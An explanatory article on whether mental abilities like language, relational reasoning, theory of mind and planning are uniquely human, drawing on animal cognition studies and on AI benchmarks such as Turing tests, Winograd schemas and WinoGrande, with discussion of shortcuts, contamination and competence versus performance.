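# Testing distinctively human mental abilities with artificial intelligence

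## Abilities that have been called uniquely human

People have long believed that they have mental abilities nothing else has. Language is usually the first example. Others are understanding other minds, reasoning by analogy, and thinking about the past and the future. For most of history, people could compare themselves only with animals. Now they can also compare themselves with computers that converse, solve puzzles and prove theorems. Researchers test the old claims by asking whether a machine can show the same ability, how it does so, and what its makers had to give it first.

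"Distinctively human" can mean distinct from other animals or distinct from machines, and an ability can be distinctive in one sense but not the other. Language has been used to draw both distinctions. Descartes argued in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that someone might build a machine that uttered words, but that it could never arrange them into a sensible reply to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. He thought that magpies and parrots also fell short, since they pronounce words without showing that they think what they say. Darwin, by contrast, saw no fundamental difference in 1871 between the mental faculties of humans and those of the higher animals, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

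Intuitive physics is the set of everyday expectations people have about objects, such as that hidden things still exist and that solid things do not pass through each other. Animals have much of this understanding. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, a review of the animal and child evidence, Laland and Seed (2021) conclude that apes, monkeys and corvids (the crow family) know enough about objects to draw inferences that simple association does not easily explain. Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026) reported evidence that orangutans and chimpanzees infer whether a hidden breadstick is intact or broken. Even chicks a few days old, reared with a single object as a substitute mother, look for it behind a screen large enough to hide it rather than one that is too small.

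Such knowledge came to look distinctively human only when engineers tried to build it and failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could acquire a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and may be simpler than it feels.

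Some psychologists explain these early expectations by core knowledge, a proposed set of innate or very early systems for representing objects, number, space and agents. Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey, who developed this account, argue that the systems are ancient and shared with other animals, but that the way children recombine and extend them, with the help of language, is unique to humans. Constructivists in the tradition of Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky doubt that so much is innate. They think children build their understanding gradually by interacting with the world and learning from other people.

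### Language and recursion

Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch made the most precise modern claim about language in 2002. They distinguished a broad language faculty, which includes hearing, memory, vocal control and much else that animals have, from a narrow part that only humans have. They proposed that this narrow part might consist only of recursion, the operation of repeatedly putting a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind. Recursion lets a sentence such as "Ann said that Ben thinks that Carol left" grow without limit, even though the vocabulary and rules are finite.

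Attempts to teach language to apes support the claim fairly well. The chimpanzee Washoe learned the meaning of over 300 signs of American Sign Language, and apes, dolphins and parrots have all learned to use symbols to ask for things and answer questions. But they mostly produce one or two symbols at a time and refer to the present. The longest recorded utterance of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, was sixteen signs long and repeated the same five words (give, orange, me, eat, you). Two-year-old children already produce varied sentences with the parts in the right grammatical relations.

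Tests of pattern learning also suggest a difference between humans and other animals. Fitch and Hauser found in 2004 that tamarin monkeys noticed regularities between neighbouring sounds but could not process sequences in which one element depended on another some distance away. Laland and Seed accept that animals show simple forms of recursion, but argue that humans differ in recognising and remembering phrase-structure rules. They leave open whether this difference reflects something specific to language or a stronger general talent for learning statistical patterns. Researchers can now also study that question by training machines on text without building in any grammar.

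### Relations between relations

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli made a broader claim in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They argued that Darwin was wrong to see human and animal minds as continuous, and that the two differ fundamentally in relational reasoning, the ability to reason about relations between things regardless of what the things are. Many animals, including bees, can tell whether two pictures are the same or different. A harder task is to match a pair of identical circles with a pair of identical stars, rather than with a circle and a star, because the relation within each pair is the same. Penn and colleagues argued that only humans reason systematically about such relations between relations, and that many other abilities depend on this, including causal reasoning, theory of mind and cultural invention.

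Chimpanzees complicate this, because they pass some second-level tasks. Experiments on causal reasoning support Penn and colleagues more strongly. In the trap task, an animal has to get food out of a tube without pushing it into a hole that traps it. Capuchins, apes and corvids learn to do this. Experimenters then move the trap so that it looks much the same but has a different function, such as serving as a bridge for the food. Most chimpanzees and corvids fail to adjust, while preschool children typically succeed.

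Chimpanzees do better at judging how far to trust a clue. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees evidence about where a reward was, then evidence against it. A weak clue might be the rattle of a treat in a shaken box, and a strong one a direct view of the treat, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. The animals kept their first belief when the contrary evidence was weaker and changed their minds when it was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted. This supposed hallmark of human rationality is therefore not unique to humans, at least in simple cases. The result barely affects Penn and colleagues' thesis, because an animal can rank two clues about a piece of food without grasping any abstract structure that would carry over to a different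 problem.

### Other minds

In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. They leaned towards yes. The case that this ability is uniquely human grew out of chimpanzees' failures in later tests. In experiments that Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published in 1996, chimpanzees begged for food from people with opaque buckets over their heads, apparently without realising that these people could not see them.

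In 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues had a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food, and the subordinate preferred food that a barrier hid from its rival. Sceptics replied that it might only be following its rival's line of gaze. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) calls this the "logical problem": any observable sign of what another animal sees is also a cue that the subject could use without any concept of seeing. Experimenters have since devised ways round this problem, though some sceptics remain unconvinced. In a 2016 study, ravens that had learned to look through a peephole treated an open peephole as a sign that an unseen competitor might be watching.

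Tracking what others believe is harder than tracking what they see, because beliefs can be false. In a false-belief task, the subject must predict what someone with an untrue belief will do. Apes had repeatedly failed such tasks before Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tried a method from infant research. They showed apes a film in which a man in a gorilla suit hits another man and hides in one of two haystacks, then leaves while his victim is away. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked when the victim came back with a stick. Across this film and a second one about a hidden stone, the apes tended to look first at the place where the victim wrongly expected to find his target. However, they could have done so by assuming that people go back to where they last saw something, and several of the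 infant studies behind the method have since failed to replicate.

Specialists disagree about whether the wider evidence shows that nonhuman primates attribute beliefs to others. Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge before belief*, concluded that these primates attribute knowledge but not belief. Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, found in three studies that rhesus monkeys could not predict what an agent with a false belief would do, though they succeeded on a closely matched control. *Knowledge before belief in non-human primates* (2026), a direct reply to the knowledge-first view, re-examines the primate evidence and argues that it fits better with primates attributing beliefs than with their not doing so.

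In *Early socio-cognitive development in non-human great apes* (Padberg, 2025), apes dug for a reward in a trough opposite a person who sometimes had not seen the reward being moved. When the person had missed the move, the apes' digging shifted towards the old location, most strongly in infants and only mildly in adults. Apes therefore seem to register another's false belief in some form, even when doing so does not help them.

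Michael Tomasello argues that humans are set apart by shared intentionality, the motivation and ability to form joint goals and communicate to achieve them. From about twelve months, human infants point to inform other people of things those people would find useful. In joint tasks, apes tend to leave once they have their own reward, while five-year-old children continue until each partner has one.

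Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested part of this idea. Three male bonobos watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A human partner sat opposite, behind a screen with or without a window, and the bonobo received the food if the partner found it. Each bonobo completed 24 trials of each type. The bonobos pointed more often and sooner when the partner had not seen the food being hidden. When the partner had seen it, the odds that they pointed were about 0.3 times as high.

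Two published letters dispute what this means. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, notes that the practice trials had taught the bonobos that a partner who saw the hiding would hand over the food without pointing. An ignorant partner would find it only a third of the time unless the bonobo pointed. Reward learning could therefore produce the same pattern. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, object that a bonobo might point with no idea of what the partner knows, much as a prisoner might bang on the window at a passing stranger and point to the key. As a sharper test, they propose checking whether a bonobo would be surprised if an ignorant person picked the right hiding place out of fifty on the first try.

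The sample is also tiny. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, welcomed the study but described the effect as present in "at least two of three bonobos" (Michigan Public, 2025). Since the food went to the bonobo, the result does not address Tomasello's point about informing others to benefit them.

### Absent times and pretend things

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis are the researchers most closely associated with mental time travel, the ability to re-live particular past events and imagine future ones. The evidence hardest to reconcile with the claim that this ability is uniquely human comes from birds. Western scrub-jays remember what food they stored, where and when, and they store more of it in a room where they have learned to expect no breakfast. Apes will pass up a lesser reward now for a tool they can use only later. In rats, brain cells that track position replay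 recent routes through a maze and also trace alternative ones. This finding led Corballis to give up the claim of a sharp break between humans and other animals.

Suddendorf and Jonathan Redshaw have defended a narrower claim, that humans are special in representing several possible futures at once. In their test, a reward drops into a tube with two exits, and the subject has to catch it. Children of three or four learn to hold a hand under each exit, but apes did not. Laland and Seed find the idea attractive but supported by little evidence, and they point out that nobody knows how to tell whether a jay that plans for breakfast is imagining the next morning.

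Pretence requires a related skill, keeping an imaginary situation separate from the real one. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested this in Kanzi, who could respond to spoken English. An experimenter pretended to fill two empty transparent cups from an empty jug, pretended to pour one of them back, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He chose correctly 68% of the time, and 68.9% of the time in a repeat with an imaginary grape, compared with 50% expected from guessing, according to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*. He received no reward or correction on the juice trials. When one cup held real juice and the other only pretend juice, he chose the real juice 77.8% of the time, so he probably wasn't mistaking the pretend juice for real juice.

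This is good evidence that an ape can follow a pretence that a human sets up. But Kanzi, who died in March 2025, was one animal with a very unusual upbringing. The psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science that it would be "a big leap" to compare him with two-year-olds, who routinely invent pretend scenes themselves.

### Many abilities, or more capacity

Animal research has cast some doubt on every candidate on this list. Laland and Seed conclude that no single trait unique to humans can explain what people achieve. They describe humans as flexible all-rounders. Other species can rival people at particular tasks, but none does so consistently across domains. Human abilities also strengthen one another as a child grows. Language improves planning, teaching spreads the use of tools, and shared attention helps children learn words.

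Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi offered a simpler explanation in 2024. They argue that humans can process more information than other animals, and that this general difference shows up in language, problem-solving and social life. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, their paper includes mathematical results in which small differences in memory capacity produce large differences in ability. For example, an animal that can hold only three items in mind cannot learn to tell the pattern ABAB from ABAA, however long it practises, but one that can hold four could. Cantlon concludes that Darwin was right that humans and other animals differ in degree, but that in cognition those differences can add up to differences of kind.

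Direct evidence for the capacity view is mixed. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that people do better than other animals on virtually all of the simple tasks in the earlier literature. Three years before, however, Laland and Seed had found few direct comparisons of working memory and self-control across species, and little sign in them of a vast human advantage. One well-known chimpanzee beat university students at remembering positions on a screen, but later students who had the same amount of practice clearly outperformed it. The anatomical evidence is more favourable, since a human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. On either view, it would be a mistake to expect one test to separate human abilities from those of other animals, and a machine could pass many separate tests and still lack the breadth that people have.

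### Language models and benchmarks

The capacity view has a parallel in computing, where larger learning systems have often been much more capable. Most of the recent comparisons between AI and people have used language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions.

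A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, commonly by rewarding it when its final answer is right. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand questions and an answer key. A benchmark's makers often give the same tasks to a group of people to get a human score for comparison.

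Language models are hard to test for a different reason than apes. An ape cannot follow written instructions or explain its choice, so the experimenter has to infer what it understands from where it looks or points. A language model can answer questions in plain English, but it learned to do so from human writing, including a great deal about beliefs, analogies and plans. Its answers may therefore reflect what people have written rather than the ability being tested.

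## What a machine's success or failure can show about the human mind

People draw three main kinds of conclusion about the mind from machines. If a machine does a task without some feature, such as a built-in grammar, the task does not require that feature. If a machine has the feature and still fails, the feature is not enough on its own. If a machine passes a test of an ability thought to be uniquely human, some people conclude that it is not. How far each conclusion holds depends on what the machine was given and on whether the test measures the ability.

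### What a task requires

People easily learn to sort pictures by whether two shapes in them are the same. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre tested feed-forward neural networks, in which signals travel only from input towards output. Networks of up to six layers did well at sorting pictures by where the shapes were, but badly at sorting them by whether the shapes were the same. A version with a form of attention did better, so the researchers concluded that feedback processes such as attention and working memory are probably important for abstract visual reasoning.

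Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, tried a much deeper feed-forward network that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. It reached high accuracy on both kinds of problem with 28,000 training pictures, where the earlier team had used a million, so these tasks do not require feedback. The earlier failures had shown only that being feed-forward does not guarantee success, because the fault might lie in a network's size or training. In general, a better machine can overturn a conclusion drawn from failure but not one drawn from a genuine success.

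Even a genuine success shows what the task requires, not how people do it. Neural networks have reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, in which a still picture seems to turn. Funke and colleagues note that in people the illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks, which the networks do not have. A machine that lacks a human feature may also have something else that makes up for it. If a language model learns grammar from trillions of words, a learner with that much text does not need built-in grammar, but a child hears far fewer words.

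### Whether an ability is uniquely human

A machine's success is weak evidence about whether other animals have an ability. A pocket calculator can do long division, but that is no reason to think a chimpanzee can. To check whether humans are the only animals with an ability, researchers have to test other species. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, an editorial introducing a collection of such research, lists findings including number skills in pigeons, crows and fish. It concludes that all vertebrates seem capable of behaviour once credited only to humans or, at most, to other primates.

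The argument is weaker still when the machine learned from human writing, which contains many products of the ability being tested. The machine's success may show that people can pass the ability on through text, but people had to have it first. A machine that developed the ability without human examples would provide more independent evidence. Either machine would still count against Descartes's separate claim that no machine could do such things.

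### Matching people without working like them

Some researchers go further and infer that a machine that behaves like people also works like them. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that this inference commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a model works as people do, its output should match human data, but its output can also match if it works differently. They compare two clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Both tell the time, but opening one wouldn't show how the other works.

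They also object that researchers count successes and failures differently. Changing an image in ways people cannot see can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who treat matches as evidence of human-like vision seldom treat such errors as evidence against it. They usually decide that the network needs adjusting.

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply similar reasoning to what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it. Many different procedures can sort a list, and brains, computers or even water pipes can carry them out, so the sorted list does not reveal which procedure produced it. An article from Radboud University, where Guest and van Rooij work, gives their comparison with tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone knew what caused them.

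The 2024 paper also makes a much stronger claim, that building a human-like mind by machine learning is infeasible. Its thought experiment gives an engineer error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them. The engineer has to find a program, below a fixed size, that picks a human-like response slightly more often than chance would. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that some method could always find such a program in a reasonable time.
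2. The engineer could then use it to tell whether a set of data follows a short, perfect rule or whether no short rule predicts it better than guessing.
3. Computer scientists already regard that problem as intractable, meaning that the time needed grows astronomically as the problem gets bigger. So no such method exists.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that misleads people about their own minds.

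*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a flaw in this proof, which covers arbitrary patterns of situations and responses although the claim is about human behaviour in particular. The objection is convincing because a method that fails on some conceivable patterns might still succeed on the human one. But it does not prove that human-like AI is feasible, and it does not affect the point about sorting. Even van Rooij and colleagues accept that a simulation can show how an ability could possibly arise.

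Guest and Martin's criticism is logically correct, but scientists rarely prove any hypothesis. A match between a machine and people can still make it more likely that the machine has an ability or works as people do. How much more likely depends on how easily the machine could have matched people in some other way.

### Passing without the ability

The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 lecture. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composers of musical pieces. Observers suspected the trainer of cheating, but Hans could perform when the trainer was absent, and a 1904 study concluded that the abilities were genuine.

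In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst worked out how a horse named Hans was tapping out correct answers to arithmetic questions. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. A horse that understood arithmetic should have succeeded in both conditions. Hans had been watching for slight changes in the questioner's expression and stopped tapping when he saw them. Questioners made these expressions involuntarily, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

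A language model can pass a test of a mental ability without having that ability. The test items, or close copies of them, may be in its training data, a problem called contamination. The model may also work out an answer from similar questions it has seen, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Or it may use a shortcut, a way of getting right answers that does not use the ability the test is meant to measure.

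Shortcuts can be hard for people to notice. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell whether an outline made of straight lines was closed or had a gap, among other lines scattered as distractions. The network scored 99.95%, compared with about 88% for people. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the experimenters changed the colour or thickness of the lines. People scored about 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

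The team then trained a second network that could use only small patches of the picture, too small to follow a whole outline. It still scored close to 90%. The distracting lines were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end meant the outline was open. The first network apparently relied on something else, because it did well on pictures where this clue misled the second. Finding a possible shortcut therefore does not prove that a particular machine uses it.

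A test can also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the general ability it is said to measure. Validity depends on who takes the test. A medical licensing exam may be a reasonable test of people, because someone who has learned that much medicine has usually picked up the practical skills that go with it. A machine may have memorised the medicine without gaining those skills.

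A control can rule out only the explanations that researchers have thought of. Psychologists have long faced this problem, and Mitchell gives an example from research on babies. In 2007 researchers showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. The researchers had checked that the infants did not simply prefer upward movement. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The original study's first author disputed this in 2015, but in 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

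### How much a pass should count

A made-up example shows how much a good control matters. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 systems have some ability, and that systems with the ability pass the test 95% of the time. Systems without it pass 60% of the time, perhaps because of contamination or a shortcut. Then 285 systems with the ability pass, and so do 420 without it. A pass therefore raises the probability that a system has the ability from 0.3 to 285/705, or about 0.40.

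Now suppose that a better control cuts the pass rate among systems without the ability to 10%. The same 285 capable systems pass, but only 70 of the others do. If a system passes, the probability that it has the ability is now about 0.80. The probability is higher because fewer systems can pass without the ability, even though the systems are no more capable than before and the score needed to pass may be the same.

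### Failing despite the ability

A system can also have an ability and fail to show it. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, what someone knows, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. They may drop toys because they cannot yet control their hands well.

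Removing such obstacles can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not have the vocal tract to speak English, but Nim Chimpsky failed to master grammar even in sign language. This makes it more likely that he was limited by his grasp of language.

Tests of machines need similar care. In one earlier experiment, researchers cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise them. The step that made a photograph unrecognisable lowered human accuracy by about 71 percentage points but machine accuracy by only 14. The researchers concluded that the machines lacked features critical to human recognition. However, they had chosen the crops at the limit of human recognition. When Funke and colleagues chose crops at their network's own limit, the probability it gave to the right answer fell by 99 percentage points. The network was as sensitive as people to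 losing a little more of the picture, but the parts that mattered were different.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much a model's performance depends on the way it is tested. They tested 13 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence ending in "chairs". They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking it anything. The models generally did better when judged by these probabilities, and some were close to chance when asked the question.

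Hu and Frank found a similar gap between how models performed when they had to produce an answer and when they only had to favour the right one from a fixed set. The gap was generally larger in smaller models, although one family of models was an exception and the trend was not statistically significant on one of the four kinds of task. When they followed one model through its training, the less demanding methods revealed abilities earlier. A small model's failure may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of understanding the question, as a young child's might.

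In the made-up example, suppose that awkward instructions cause half of the capable systems to fail the well-controlled test. Then 150 capable systems fail along with 630 others, so a failure lowers the probability that a system has the ability only from 0.3 to about 0.19. Simplifying a test does not always help, because a choice between two answers is easier to guess and may let more systems pass without the ability.

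We also easily forget how often people fail. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) calls judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". People got about 12% of the closed-outline pictures wrong, but we wouldn't conclude from those errors that they don't know what a closed outline is.

### Mitchell's six principles

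Mitchell argues that AI researchers should borrow more of their methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. She recommends six principles:

1. Be aware of the tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling may be terrified.
2. Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other ways the subject could have succeeded.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability carries over to new versions.
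4. Find out how the system gets its answers. On a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC, models sometimes produced the right answer but described a rule the designers had not intended.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study errors, and publish negative results. For example, GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent, which is a sign of its training to predict words.

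## Tests meant to tell people from machines: conversation and commonsense questions

The best-known test of machine intelligence comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, called the Turing test, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

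The game resembles the challenge Descartes set, since the machine must reply sensibly to whatever the interrogator types. Turing predicted that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no better than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes (Popular AI, 2026, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*). A machine would then win at least 30% of games. Researchers now usually require 50%, the rate expected if the interrogator were guessing.

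### A three-party test with current models

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that three language models could get interrogators to pick them as the person 50% of the time. They recruited 126 students and 158 online participants and randomly assigned each to be an interrogator or a human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes said which was the person. The two groups played 1,023 games.

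In some games, the researchers told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In others, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats. The results below are from Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

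| System | Persona | Length of chat | Share of games in which interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
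| ELIZA | no | 15 minutes | 17% |

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fell short of the 50% standard, though both beat Turing's 30%. The 30% standard is low, given that ELIZA won 23% of the short games by following a script. Some interrogators took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI assistant.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the models can appear human but may not be able to work out how to do so on their own. The researchers chose the persona after trying several, so they supplied some of the knowledge of how a convincing stranger behaves. However, a human actor would also want instructions for a role, and developers train these models to be polite and thorough assistants, so a model that fails without a persona may be behaving as it was trained to.

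A perfect imitation of a person would be picked as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 was picked 73% of the time, so it fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did. Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12% asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Linguistic style made up 27% of the reasons they gave, and the flow of the conversation another 23%. They tended to trust witnesses who made small typing errors or did not know something. Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than the intelligence Turing had in mind.

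Interrogators could probably do better. The students were slightly more accurate than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about life on their own campus. Interrogators in the second experiment still did poorly with extra time, although GPT-5's lead over 50% was only marginally significant.

Companies have begun to run similar tests by video. In October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus said that 26 of 54 people took its Griffin-Lite system for a real person after a one-minute call (Zhang Mengran, 2026, *First to Pass the "Video Turing Test"*). Only 2.4% had done so with the company's previous system. One minute gives people very little time to probe the system, but it has to get facial expressions, tone of voice and interruptions right as well as words.

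### Imitation beyond conversation

How people describe a picture or where they look can also distinguish them from machines. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were writing captions, giving the first word that comes to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour in a picture, naming its objects, and moving the eyes over it. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges tried to tell which responses came from people.

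In most of these tests, a judge looked at a single response or a finished conversation and could not ask questions. The preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports that judges recognised human contributions to conversations as human 66% of the time, and machine contributions as machine-made 47% of the time. On every task, the average of the two accuracy rates was between about 53% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

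Some of these near-passes reflect the judges' limits more than the machines' abilities. When the researchers laid one set of eye movements over different pictures, judges still did no better than chance. They evidently did not know what human eye movements should look like, so a machine did not have to imitate them well.

Judges did far better when they could ask questions. In a live version, they chatted with a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo and identified the machine every time. The model sometimes revealed itself by refusing to answer a question because it was an AI. When the researchers used LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards turned off, judges made some mistakes, though fewer as the conversations got longer. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore failed every time partly because of how its developers had trained it to behave.

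Simple computer programs could often detect machine responses that people missed. One program, given captions without the pictures, recognised 83% of the machine-written ones, compared with 46% for people. Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, was the hardest system for people to detect in conversation and the easiest for the program. The programs had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples. When Zhang and colleagues retrained them on as few examples as people had seen in a practice session, people did better on captions, but the program still did better on word associations. Whether a machine is "indistinguishable" from a person therefore depends on who is judging and what they have practised on.

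The study also found little connection between imitating people and doing a task well. One captioning system, GIT, scored higher than another, BLIP, on standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP passed as human more often. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a half-hidden dog that people mistake for a wolf. A machine that also says "wolf" imitates people well but misidentifies the animal. An imitation test can show that a machine reproduces the behaviour a particular judge expects. It provides only weak evidence about reasoning unless the judge tests for it, and few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did.

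### Winograd schemas

The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that a machine could not pass by changing the subject or acting the part of a moody teenager. In 2011 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose history Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, review. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a sentence of this kind in the 1970s. Each item is a pair of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and the machine has to say what the pronoun refers to. The most famous one is:

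- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too *big*. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too *small*. What is too small?

The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar does not help, because "it" could refer to either noun in either sentence. A person relies on knowing that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside. If it does not fit, either the object is too big or the container is too small.

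Levesque expected word statistics to fail because the two sentences differ by only one word. A program might count how often "big" appears near "trophy" and near "suitcase" in a large collection of text, but both objects come in large and small sizes, so the counts are almost useless for deciding which one is the problem. A program that always chooses the first noun gets one sentence right and the other wrong, which is no better than guessing.

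The question writer has to choose the words carefully. Levesque gave an example of a bad question, in which women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or, in the other version, "carcinogenic". Pills cannot be pregnant, so a program can answer without understanding why the women stopped taking them.

For several years the test worked as intended. In 2018, the first system to do better than chance scored 57.1% on the original 285 examples, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, scored 90.1% after further training, about as well as people do.

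A language model can use much more than counts of word pairs. One method is to replace "it" with each noun in turn and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the resulting sentences. These probabilities depend on the whole sentence, including "doesn't fit in" and "because", and the model's training text contains many sentences about things that do not fit. Researchers also trained the models on large numbers of similar problems. Levesque had been right about the statistical methods of his time, but the test could not settle whether this richer kind of prediction amounted to common sense.

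In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested popular language models on Winograd schema sentence pairs without extra training on such problems. They gave credit for a pair only when a model got both sentences right, and the models performed at chance. Part of the earlier success on these problems must have come from the extra training and from a scoring rule that rewarded half-solved pairs.

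### How WinoGrande filtered out easy items

With only 285 examples, a few careless ones could matter a good deal. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems, and developed a way to remove those that a machine could solve from surface cues. This is a form of adversarial filtering, in which researchers use one machine to find and discard the items that are too easy for it. They proceeded as follows:

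1. Paid online workers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a key word. Other workers checked that people agreed on the answers and that word association alone did not give them away.
2. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the items and set those items aside. They then used it to convert each remaining item into a long list of numbers that summarised the text.
3. They trained 64 very simple classifiers to guess the answers from these numbers. Each classifier learned from a different random sample and then guessed the answers to items outside its sample.
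4. They worked out how often the classifiers had guessed each item correctly. If the rate was 75% or more, they considered the item too predictable, and they removed the 500 most predictable ones.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 with new samples until few predictable items were left.

In one discarded pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because it found them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. Both sentences make sense, and word counts for "balls" and "blocks" would not solve them. But "loved" and "exciting" are both positive, and "ignored" and "dull" are both negative. A classifier that had learned this pattern from other items could answer correctly by matching the tone.

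About 12,000 items remained after filtering. People got 94% of the test items right and the best model 79.1%, so the filter had restored a clear gap. The gap had narrowed by 2023, when OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% for GPT-4.

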